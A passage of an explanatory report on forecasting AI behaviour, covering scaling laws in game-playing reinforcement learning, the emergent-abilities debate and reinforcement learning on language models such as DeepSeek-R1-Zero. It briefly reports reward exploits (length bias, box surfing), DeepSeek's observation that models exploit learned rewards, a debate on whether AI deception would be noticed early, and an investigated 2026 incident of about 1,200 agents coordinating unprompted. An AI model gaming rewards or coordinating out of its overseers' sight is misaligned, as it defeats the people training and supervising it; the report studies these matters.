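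Jones wondered whether performance would spike, which might have meant that a model had discovered a key insight. No spikes appeared, but Jones warns that this could be specific to Hex and its simple rules. Elo ratings also assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings are useless, so a smooth Elo curve is reassuring only in games where better players beat worse ones fairly consistently.

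Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces, rotating a quarter of the board after each move. They varied the width of the network from 4 to 256 neurons per layer and repeated each training run with six random seeds. The two games gave almost the same scaling exponents, although a player has at most 7 available moves in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago.

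| Game | α for network size | α for compute | Where the upward trend stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Not fitted | About 1.3 | Perfect play |
| Connect Four | 0.88 | 0.55 | Perfect play |
| Pentago | 0.87 | 0.55 | Close to perfect play |
| Oware | Rises, then falls | Not fitted | Short of the best play that similar agents reach |
| Checkers | Rises, then falls | Not fitted | Beyond a certain network size |

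A forecast based only on Connect Four would have been almost exactly right for Pentago but poor for Hex. An agent with ten times its opponent's compute should take about 78 per cent of the points in Connect Four and 95 per cent in Hex. Neumann and Gros do not know why the exponents differ, but suggest that the type of game or the design of the network may be the cause.

Neumann and Gros also extended their line to two DeepMind systems, AlphaGo Zero and the original AlphaZero. If the line applies to them, both systems had networks up to 100 times too small for the compute DeepMind used. They stress that Go and chess are far larger games and that DeepMind used a different type of network, so this is a guess that still needs testing.

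### Where bigger networks played worse

The last two rows of the table come from their later work, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). In checkers and in Oware, a traditional African board game, strength rose steadily with network size, then abruptly began to fall. At least in Oware, the agents still had room to improve, since agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings. A forecaster who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have wrongly predicted that strength would keep rising.

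Neumann and Gros attribute the fall to the games' rules. In both games, players remove pieces until one side has none left, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. Agents therefore see those positions unusually often in training. In Oware, larger networks evaluated late positions better than smaller networks did, but early ones worse. The largest network at first improved on early positions, then lost some of that skill as training continued. The gain in late positions did not make up for the loss in early ones, because the search can handle a nearly empty board by brute force and relies on the network most in the opening.

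Forecasters can check for this property in a game's rules before any training. Chess can end in checkmate on a fairly full board, and a game of Go ends with many stones in place, so if the explanation is right, neither game should show the same fall. The explanation is still tentative because it rests on two games, the pattern is harder to see in checkers, and removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem in Oware.

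### Agents without an opponent

Most reinforcement learning has no opponent to rate an agent against, and the agent's score in points may rise unevenly as it gains skill. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) observe that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. A forecaster who extended the slow early part of the curve would probably be too pessimistic.

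To remove the uneven difficulty, they replace each score with the smallest amount of compute that any network of the same family needs to reach it, which they call intrinsic performance. If averaging 15 points takes at least 1 unit of compute and averaging 20 takes at least 1.3, those scores become 1 and 1.3. Intrinsic performance followed a power law in network size and amount of experience in every environment they tried, including a one-against-one version of Dota 2.

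The method can predict how much experience a larger network will need to reach 20 points, but it cannot predict a score that no agent has reached, because nobody knows how much training that score requires. Hilton and colleagues write that without a measure that rises smoothly by itself, they "cannot extrapolate to unseen performance levels". They found such a measure in two of their environments. In Dota 2 it was a rating similar to Elo, and in CoinRun, where the agent either collects a coin or doesn't, it was the ratio of failures to successes.

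Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, adapted Elo ratings to single agents in StarPilot and Craftax, two games with procedurally generated levels. Their fitted laws accurately predicted the performance, best settings and best division of resources for training runs with up to 100 times the compute. They then used the laws to set a new record in Craftax.

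These forecasts still begin with small runs in the same environment. Hilton and colleagues found that, to use compute efficiently, a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training in Dota 2 as in a simple task of labelling handwritten digits, and nobody could have worked out that factor from the digit task.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The share of problems a model solves cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a rising line has to bend eventually. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fit an S-shaped curve:

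*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / ( 1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)^*B* )

*R* is the share of problems solved after compute *C*, *R*₀ is the share at the start, and *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model might start at 0.30 and have a ceiling of 0.60, with *C*ₘ at 4,000 hours of processor time and *B* at 1. It should reach 0.45 after 4,000 hours, 0.54 after 16,000 and about 0.57 after 32,000.

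Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 hours of processor time. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the second half of the run followed it closely. Three repeats of a shorter run gave a margin of error of about 0.02 for the curve's ceiling. The forecasts also showed that the method with the best early results may not be the best in the long run. Small batches of problems gave better results at first, but larger batches reached a higher ceiling.

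Such a curve describes one exact training recipe. In an early version of the researchers' recipe, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some other settings made training unstable, and the curve can't be used to predict the results of a run that breaks down.

Doubling the compute is also a modest extrapolation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found extrapolation highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but more variable in coding and planning. It compared the S-shaped curve with a formula in which performance keeps rising by the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly, with an average *R*² above 0.99. Only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling, so these data can't show where improvement will stop.

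Even the score is a narrow measure. Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, the model kept improving on the held-out problems while its results on outside tests stagnated. Someone who had correctly forecast the improvement would have been wrong to expect the same on the outside tests.

### What AlphaZero learned about chess, and when

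Jones can say how much compute a near-perfect Hex player needs without referring to Hex strategy. This makes scaling laws appealing, but it also limits them, because they don't show what an agent has learned. To find that out, somebody has to look at its games or inside its network.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined what AlphaZero's network represented at different stages of training. The team, which included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, saved copies of the network throughout a million training steps. They ran each copy on about 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the numbers that its layers produced. Then they tested whether a weighted sum of those numbers could recover a human chess concept, such as how safe the king is or whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. If the sum works for the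 copy from step 64,000 but not for the one from step 16,000, the network came to represent that information, or something closely related, between those steps.

The team tested more than a hundred concepts, some of their own and others from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Many became easier to recover from about step 32,000, only 3 per cent of the way through training. Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was almost impossible to recover at first. It became much easier to recover after 16,000 steps, and the improvement levelled off at 128,000. AlphaZero's choice of moves changed quickly in the same period. Early in training, its estimate of who was winning depended mostly on which pieces each side had. King safety and the freedom of pieces to move became important only later.

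A chess teacher could have guessed that order, since beginners also count pieces before they worry about anything subtler. The timing would have been much harder to guess, and a power law for ratings does not predict it. A second training run developed the concepts in a remarkably similar way, so the first run would have been a good guide for forecasting the second.

The method needs a finished training run and a list of existing human concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, so no list of human concepts can be complete. Its researchers extracted some new concepts from the network and taught them to four of the world's top grandmasters, who then did better on test positions. McGrath and colleagues also caution that recovering a concept from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Both studies offer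 only limited help in forecasting a strategy, but they show how much a single rating leaves out.

### Sudden abilities in language models

Researchers began to dispute the gap between a smooth score and particular skills publicly with language models. As these models grow, they get steadily better at predicting the next word of a text. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic contrasted this with skills that seemed to arrive abruptly, such as three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of these sums right, while the version with 13 billion got 8 per cent and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Later that year Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which made unpredictability from smaller models part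 of what "emergent" means and became the most cited work on the subject.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring was to blame for the apparent jumps. If a sum has a three-digit answer, every digit must be right, and errors in the digits are independent, then a model that gets 8 per cent of sums right gets each digit right about 43 per cent of the time. A model that gets 80 per cent of sums right gets each digit right about 93 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement, but the parameter count rose more than thirteenfold between the two models, and the smaller one was clearly already learning to add.

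The effect is stronger in longer tasks. If one mistake ruins a 20-step task, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

| Accuracy per step | Steps right out of 20, on average | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

A reader could have forecast the ability from the first column, but one who sees only the last column will think it appeared with almost no warning.

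The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the estimated accuracy per step, though. If the true accuracy could be from 94 to 96 per cent, the chance of completing the task could be from 29 to 44 per cent. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. If a model knows the right method for 80 per cent of tasks and carries it out perfectly, but gets every step wrong on the rest, its accuracy per step is 80 per cent. It completes 80 per cent of the tasks, while the calculation predicts 1 per cent.

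Others overstated the argument when they repeated it. CSET reports that the science committee of the US House of Representatives described the work on emergent abilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". But Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scores might hide gradual improvement, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. A program that gets 19 steps out of 20 right, for example, may be worthless to its user.

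The dispute left open whether anyone could find a threshold before a model crossed it. Charlie Snell and colleagues at UC Berkeley attempted this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on the task, which makes the jump appear in smaller models. They varied the amount of extra training, measured how far the jump moved, and used this to estimate where it would appear without extra training. In some cases, this correctly predicted whether models with up to four times the compute would have the ability.

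That is a real but short-range forecast, and the curves Khatri and colleagues fitted in 2025 extended to only two to three times the compute used in the fit. Snell and colleagues' method also requires the forecaster to name the ability and supply examples of it.

### When the movement itself changes

The scoring explanation suits addition well. It is less convincing for the simulated humanoid that throws itself at its target when its network is shallow and walks upright once the network passes a critical depth. Part of the jump may come from counting only the time the humanoid spends near its goal. But if its balance had improved bit by bit, as in the table, one would expect it to walk a little further before falling with each increase in depth. Instead, the humanoid with a shallow network lunges rather than walking a short distance.

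Gradual improvement could still be the cause of a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose lunging earns 12 points whatever the size of the network, while walking would earn 4 points with a small network, 8 with a medium one and 16 with a large one. An agent that learns from reward will lunge with the first two and walk with the third, scoring 12, 12 and 16. The scores and videos of the smaller agents show no sign of the coming change, although the value of walking doubled at every step. Something similar may have happened in the hide-and-seek variant with moving food, where the hiders gave up building a large fort once the area they had to enclose grew slightly too big.

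This is only a possible explanation for the humanoid, and a researcher could test it by forcing the smaller networks to practise walking and measuring how well they do. The test illustrates why forecasting is difficult, since a forecaster has to know that walking is an option and estimate its value before the agent uses it. Walking is an obvious option, but levering oneself over a wall, as the humanoid with 256 layers did, is less so, and none of the hide-and-seek designers thought of riding on a box.

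### Would dangerous abilities give warning?

In a letter to his readers, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng concluded from Schaeffer and colleagues' paper that we would notice machines learning to deceive people early enough to have plenty of time to stop it. He expects their first attempts to be as clumsy as those of his children, aged five and three, who tried to deceive him in a game of hide-and-seek. The girl hid in a closet and had her brother say that she was in the bathroom, but she whispered the instructions so loudly that Ng heard them all.

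Ng compares apparent jumps to a combination lock with ten digits. A program that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time opens the lock on only about 35 per cent of attempts, but anyone who counts correct digits can see how close it is. He adds that the public was surprised when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, although Go programs had been improving for years. He is confident that people will spot problems in time as long as they keep monitoring their systems and deliberately trying to make them misbehave, which developers call red-teaming.

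His argument is strong for an ability that somebody is already measuring in parts, but much weaker for one that nobody has thought of. Ng heard the whisper because he knew the game and what cheating at it would sound like. CSET makes the general point that we can't predict capabilities we didn't think to measure, and box surfing is an example.

Even when researchers know which danger to look for, they may not know how to measure it. CSET describes an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which teams spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. The model did not seem to help. It is hard to say what to measure here, in the way one can count correct digits in arithmetic, or what score would show that a future model had begun to make a difference. Tests can also understate what a model can do. Some models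 became much better at mathematics, without further training, when asked to "think step by step", so tests run before people discovered this would have placed them too low on the curve.

Abilities that improve gradually with compute can still improve suddenly over time. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on its model o3 as on its predecessor o1. In Hex, a tenfold increase turns an even match into one that the stronger player wins about 95 per cent of the time, although Jones's curve has no jumps. People who test only finished models may find that one release rarely completes a 20-step task and the next usually does. Researchers in Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 forecasting contest badly underestimated the following year's language models, even on tests they could already see. Testing copies of a model at intervals during training,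 as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero, would give earlier warning of the abilities being tested for.

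## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

The hide-and-seek agents began with random networks, whereas a language model has already trained on trillions of words, most of them written by people, before reinforcement learning starts. A forecaster can therefore look for a behaviour beforehand by giving the model questions and reading what it writes. How much this helps depends on whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, which researchers have debated since 2025.

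### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. The team started from a base model, a network trained only to continue text. Developers usually train such a model next on worked examples, but the team skipped this step because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover.

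The reward had two equally weighted parts. One was for a correct final answer, which a program could check against a known solution or by running the model's code on test cases. The other was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, but none to check a step, go back or try another approach, and neither part of the reward was specifically for doing these things.

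DeepSeek used a relative of PPO called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and training compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each correct one gets a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question, so training can only strengthen something the model already does at least occasionally.

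On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. The answers grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) to thousands, and more and more of them included checks of earlier steps and attempts at other methods. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, and one version interrupted its algebra with the phrase "aha moment".

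Guo and colleagues expected unrestricted training to encourage new ways of reasoning, and were broadly right, but they report no forecast of self-checking in particular. R1-Zero also learned, or at least kept, an unwanted habit of mixing English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. That was easier to foresee, since the base model's training text was mostly in those two languages and the reward did not depend on which one the model used.

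*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same report, explains that the score and the length of the answers both jumped at step 8,200 because the team doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Somebody who saw only the training curves might have taken the jump for a sudden insight, but knowing the training schedule would have led them to expect a change at about that point.

### What the base model could already do

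Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested how much of this behaviour was new. They gave 500 mathematics questions to the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The base model produced a fair number of self-checks, with words such as "wait" and "aha", before any reinforcement learning. So did nearly all the other base models they tried.

DeepSeek's own account makes this less surprising. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the base model's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The company did not include those answers deliberately, but it concludes that the base model had seen a significant volume of worked reasoning. It describes reinforcement learning as selecting and improving good answers from those the base model can already generate.

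R1-Zero checked itself more often than its base model, but Liu and colleagues at Sea AI Lab found that its answers with self-checks were not necessarily more accurate than those without. Counting the word "wait" is therefore a poor way to measure reasoning. Checking may still help, because the model may check more on harder questions.

Answer length is a poor measure too. Liu and colleagues at Sea AI Lab point out that GRPO divides the adjustment for each answer by the answer's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, training penalises each token with a weight of 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer but only 0.00025 in a 4,000-token one. Because longer wrong answers are penalised less per token, the model drifts towards writing them. When the researchers removed the division, wrong answers stopped growing ever longer and accuracy did not suffer. They suggest that this bias may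 explain part of the growth in length that others had read as a sign of deeper thought.

*R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that when researchers rewarded small models directly for length, after the models had already been trained to follow instructions, the answers became much longer but accuracy stayed about the same.

The length bias resembles the loophole that let Karl Sims's simulated creatures score for walking by falling over. In both cases the formula rewarded something the designers had not intended, and someone reading it carefully could have found the flaw before training. A forecaster who had read a few hundred of the base model's answers would have seen self-checking in them, and could have guessed that training would make it more common if it helped. Liu and colleagues at Sea AI Lab read such answers only after R1-Zero had become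 famous, so they explained the behaviour rather than forecasting it. But anyone can easily run the same check on the next base model.

A check of what a model can do before reinforcement learning has to use the right prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 per cent on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 0.0 per cent when the question was placed inside DeepSeek's prompt. Reinforcement learning that started from DeepSeek's prompt would seem to teach the model mathematics from nothing, although much of the gain would only restore ability that the prompt had disrupted.

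### One attempt or 256

Researchers call training of this kind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The most influential sceptical study of it comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They asked whether a trained model can solve problems that its base model cannot solve at all. A single attempt can't answer this, because a model that fails once might succeed on the tenth try. They therefore used a measure called pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

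pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The two made-up problems below show how training can raise the score for one attempt and lower it for many.

| | Problem A, each attempt | Problem B, each attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

After training, this model is far more useful to someone who asks once. But it can no longer solve problem B, which the base model would almost certainly have solved within 256 attempts.

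Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those problems and 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
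| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150 of training, the model improved by 16 points on its training problems but by only 3 on new ones, while the share of new problems it could solve in 256 attempts kept falling.

Similar patterns appeared in code and in questions about images, and with several families of models. In one comparison on 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a set of programming problems, the trained model failed four that its starting model had solved and solved one that its starting model had not. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have produced them itself, though this check used only two problems.

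A model given 256 attempts could get some answers right by guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would hit it about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. On the AIME, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The results for code followed the same pattern, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests.

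The paper's claim that base models always overtake trained ones at high *k* (many attempts per problem) is too strong, given some of its own results. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the models trained with six different algorithms all scored slightly higher than the base model, even with 256 attempts (96.4 to 97.4 per cent, against 96.2). On the 821 new problems, three of the six beat the base model, each by less than a percentage point. It is much safer to conclude that these runs added little to what the models could do than that training always reduces it.

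Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to how a language model explores. A program learning Go from scratch can try legal moves at random, but a random string of words is nonsense and earns no reward. A language model therefore has to start from the habits it learned from text, and those habits determine what it tries. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group of attempts in 625 will contain a correct answer to learn from. Training on answers written by a stronger model does not have this limit, and in their tests it raised the score at every number of attempts.

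They left open whether much longer training would change the result. Their main run lasted 450 steps and used about 460,000 answers, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and used about 5.3 million. Their models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1-Zero.

### New abilities or steadier old ones

Later studies tracked individual problems instead of averages. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) picked out the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested the model on them after every pass through the training data. A noticeable share became solvable, both among problems like those in training and on a separate test. As training continued, the model lost the ability to solve other problems, which increasingly offset these gains. The average score can therefore stay flat or fall even when the model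 has learned to solve new problems. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised the model's score with 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult tests.

The label "unsolvable" is unreliable here, because a model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average has about a 43 per cent chance of failing it 256 times in a row. Some of the problems in this group would therefore look newly solvable even if the base model took the test again. The finding that training on the hardest group raised the overall score is less open to this doubt, because it does not depend on having sorted the test problems correctly.

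*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes distinguishing three possible effects of training: preserving correct methods that the model rarely uses, making its usual correct methods more reliable, and discovering new ones. Ordinary training mainly makes the usual methods more reliable. The paper's modified method improved single-attempt scores, mostly by preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could sometimes solve. The paper calls for developers to report, along with a model's final score, how many such problems it can no longer solve, and that number would also help forecasters.

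*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a possible reconciliation, in which training lets a model solve problems that were out of its reach without teaching it any new kind of step. The explanation relies on the same arithmetic that can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump, since one wrong step ruins a long answer. A base model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy per step to 90 per cent, it will succeed 12 per cent of the time.

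On this account, both sides are partly right, and they disagree about whether to count steps or finished solutions. This gives forecasters another reason to measure the base model's accuracy on single steps as well as on whole problems, and to estimate how much training will raise it.

Other researchers have studied the networks' internal activity. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) scored patterns of activity in a network by how strongly they were linked to reasoning. Thirteen of them scored about zero early in reinforcement learning but clearly above zero by the end. The researchers take this as direct evidence that training builds new reasoning behaviour. It is suggestive, but patterns selected because their scores rose will show a rise whatever the cause. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion,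 finding that training changed which answers the model gave without reshaping how the network represented arithmetic errors. Both results can be true, since a network may gain some internal patterns while its representation of arithmetic errors stays the same.

For short training runs on small models, the evidence favours the sceptics, although training does add some abilities at the edge of what the base model can do. A large sample of the base model's answers is therefore useful for forecasting the kind of strategy, because it already shows most of what training will strengthen, but it is a poor guide to the score. In Yue and colleagues' main run, the base model's 69.1 per cent with 256 attempts was a correct upper limit for the trained model's single-attempt score on new problems, which reached only 28.3 per cent. Fitting a curve to the early part of training, as Khatri and colleagues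 did, forecasts the score much more precisely.

### Self-play with words

Language models can also train against themselves, much as the hiders and seekers did. An early attempt, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), trained models on a negotiation game with three kinds of objective, from fully cooperative to strictly competitive. In the strictly competitive version, the models barely improved because they adapted too closely to playing against themselves. A forecaster who relied on this result would have expected little from competitive self-play.

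A year later, *SPIRAL* (2025) reported the opposite. Its models played multi-turn, text-based zero-sum games against continually improving versions of themselves. Across four models, scores on eight reasoning tests outside the games rose by up to 10 per cent. Self-play also worked better than training the models to copy 25,000 games by expert players. Different games improved different skills, and even a model already trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks improved somewhat.

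This looks like much better transfer than in hide-and-seek, where experience of building forts did not improve an agent's final score at building shelters. The difference is probably that the language models learned to reason from their training text, while the hide-and-seek agents had only the game to learn from. Working out an opponent's options and working through the cases of a mathematics problem draw on similar writing in that text, so practice at one may strengthen habits that help with the other.

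The comparison favours the language models, however, because "up to 10 per cent" is the best result rather than the typical one. Some of the gain might also come from changes that have little to do with strategy, such as finishing answers properly or handling a prompt better. Giving the base model the prompt that suits it best before measuring any gain would help to separate these effects from better strategy. Comparing the two models' mathematics scores with 256 attempts as well as one would show whether the games had added abilities or made existing ones more reliable.

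Transfer doesn't seem to be automatic either. *Stratagem* (2026), a later method for training on games, names domain specificity, where the reasoning a model learns can stay tied to the game, as one of two basic barriers. It therefore gives the reasoning from some games more weight than the reasoning from others when updating the model, and reports strong transfer to mathematics, general reasoning and code. If the barrier is real, a forecaster can't assume that any game with a winner will make a language model better at mathematics.

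### Conventions that nobody chose

Groups of language-model agents can settle on shared conventions without being told to. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) studied this with a naming game, in which pairs of agents each choose a name from a list and their payoff depends on whether the names match. Each agent's prompt includes a record of its earlier rounds, but the networks do not change, so the agents learn from experience without reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

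The groups reliably converged on one name. Theory would have led a forecaster to expect that much, because any name will do as long as everybody uses it. Theory says nothing about which name wins, since every name on the list is an equally good equilibrium. The results of repeated runs with two names were far from even:

| Names on offer | Winning name | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
| Q and M | M | 40 of 40 |
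| X and Y | X | 40 of 40 |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | 40 of 40 |
| F and J | F | 24 of 40 |

The first three results are very predictable once someone has seen a few runs. The last is barely distinguishable from chance, since tossing a coin would produce a split at least that uneven in about a quarter of such experiments.

A forecaster could make better predictions than theory does by asking individual agents for their first choice before they have any history. When agents could choose from all 26 letters, they favoured A from the start, and groups settled on A. But the share of agents that prefer a name is a poor estimate of the share of groups that will adopt it, and could be far too low. Each successful match makes a name more attractive in later rounds, so a modest preference in individuals can grow into near-certainty in a group.

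Coordination can also arise without anyone intending it. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents being tested at OpenAI worked together in ways nobody had set up. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### What changes for a forecaster

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, in language models as in hide-and-seek, and details of the training code can matter as much as the stated objective. In hide-and-seek, batch size determined whether hiders learned to defend against ramps. Dividing by answer length during training may have made a language model more long-winded. Someone who reads only the task description will miss these effects.

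Of the differences between language models and hide-and-seek agents, the language model's prior knowledge from text helps forecasters most. An untrained hide-and-seek agent moves aimlessly, so watching it gives almost no indication that agents will later build forts. Before reinforcement learning, a base model's first thousand answers already contain many of the habits that training will later favour. Text also supplies unwanted habits, such as R1-Zero's mixing of languages, and the same sample would reveal some of those.

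A language model's strategy space is much harder to search than that of hide-and-seek. A tester could have found box surfing by trying each of a few actions from each of a few places. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are already 10¹⁵ possible sequences of three tokens, and R1-Zero's answers ran to thousands of tokens, so nobody can search this space exhaustively. The base model is very unlikely to produce most of these sequences at first, but training can make a very rare answer common if it scores well. A sample of a thousand answers taken before training will probably not include it, since a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

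A person can read R1-Zero's written attempts at a problem and notice a new method while it is still rare. The hide-and-seek team had to infer strategies from movements and counts of locked boxes. But the text a model writes partly reflects how people trained it. For the released model R1, DeepSeek first had people rewrite reasoning in a natural, conversational style and trained the model on the results. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the vivid style mostly reflects this engineering and could lead users to trust the model more than they should. Forecasters should also be careful about treating the written reasoning as a full record of what the network computes.

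Finally, most language models that people use are trained on several rewards at once. R1's later training added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, which came from other neural networks, and one for keeping to a single language. The language reward was the share of words in the right language, and DeepSeek found that it made the model slightly less accurate. Suppose that mixing languages raises a model's chance of a correct answer from 60 to 65 per cent but puts a fifth of the words in the wrong language. Mixing then earns more reward on accuracy alone (0.65 against 0.60) but less when the language reward is added (1.45 against 1.60). A forecaster therefore has to know how large each effect is, as well as what the rewards are for.

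Exploits are even harder to predict when the reward comes from a neural network, because nobody can tell from inspecting the network what it will score highly. DeepSeek had seen models exploit such rewards in long training runs, so it kept them out of R1-Zero and used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. This was a sensible use of precedent, because DeepSeek could predict that longer training would make an exploit more likely, even though it could not say which one would appear.

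Different stages of training also affected different scores. R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, at 79.8 per cent against 77.9, and much higher on a test of how well people like its answers. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8 per cent, down from R1-Zero's 88.1. Correctly predicting the small gain on the AIME would have given a forecaster no reason to expect a nine-point loss on the olympiad.

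## How forecasts of AI behaviour have turned out

Most of the forecasts discussed so far are reconstructions of what somebody could have worked out before training began. Some people have written down forecasts about AI in advance and graded them afterwards. Most of these concern numbers, such as a test score or a company's revenue. Written predictions of a new kind of behaviour are rarer and much harder to grade.

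### Test scores, revenue and risk ratings

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened. Nearly three quarters of the forecasters reported some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

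| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
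| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. This is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others. Forecasters who knew the results of OpenAI's o3 also had less progress to predict, since it had raised the starting scores to 24 per cent on FrontierMath and about 72 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

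Among the benchmarks, the forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Judging by the reasons a few dozen forecasters gave, some had not extended the existing trend, and many assumed that companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look good at hacking.

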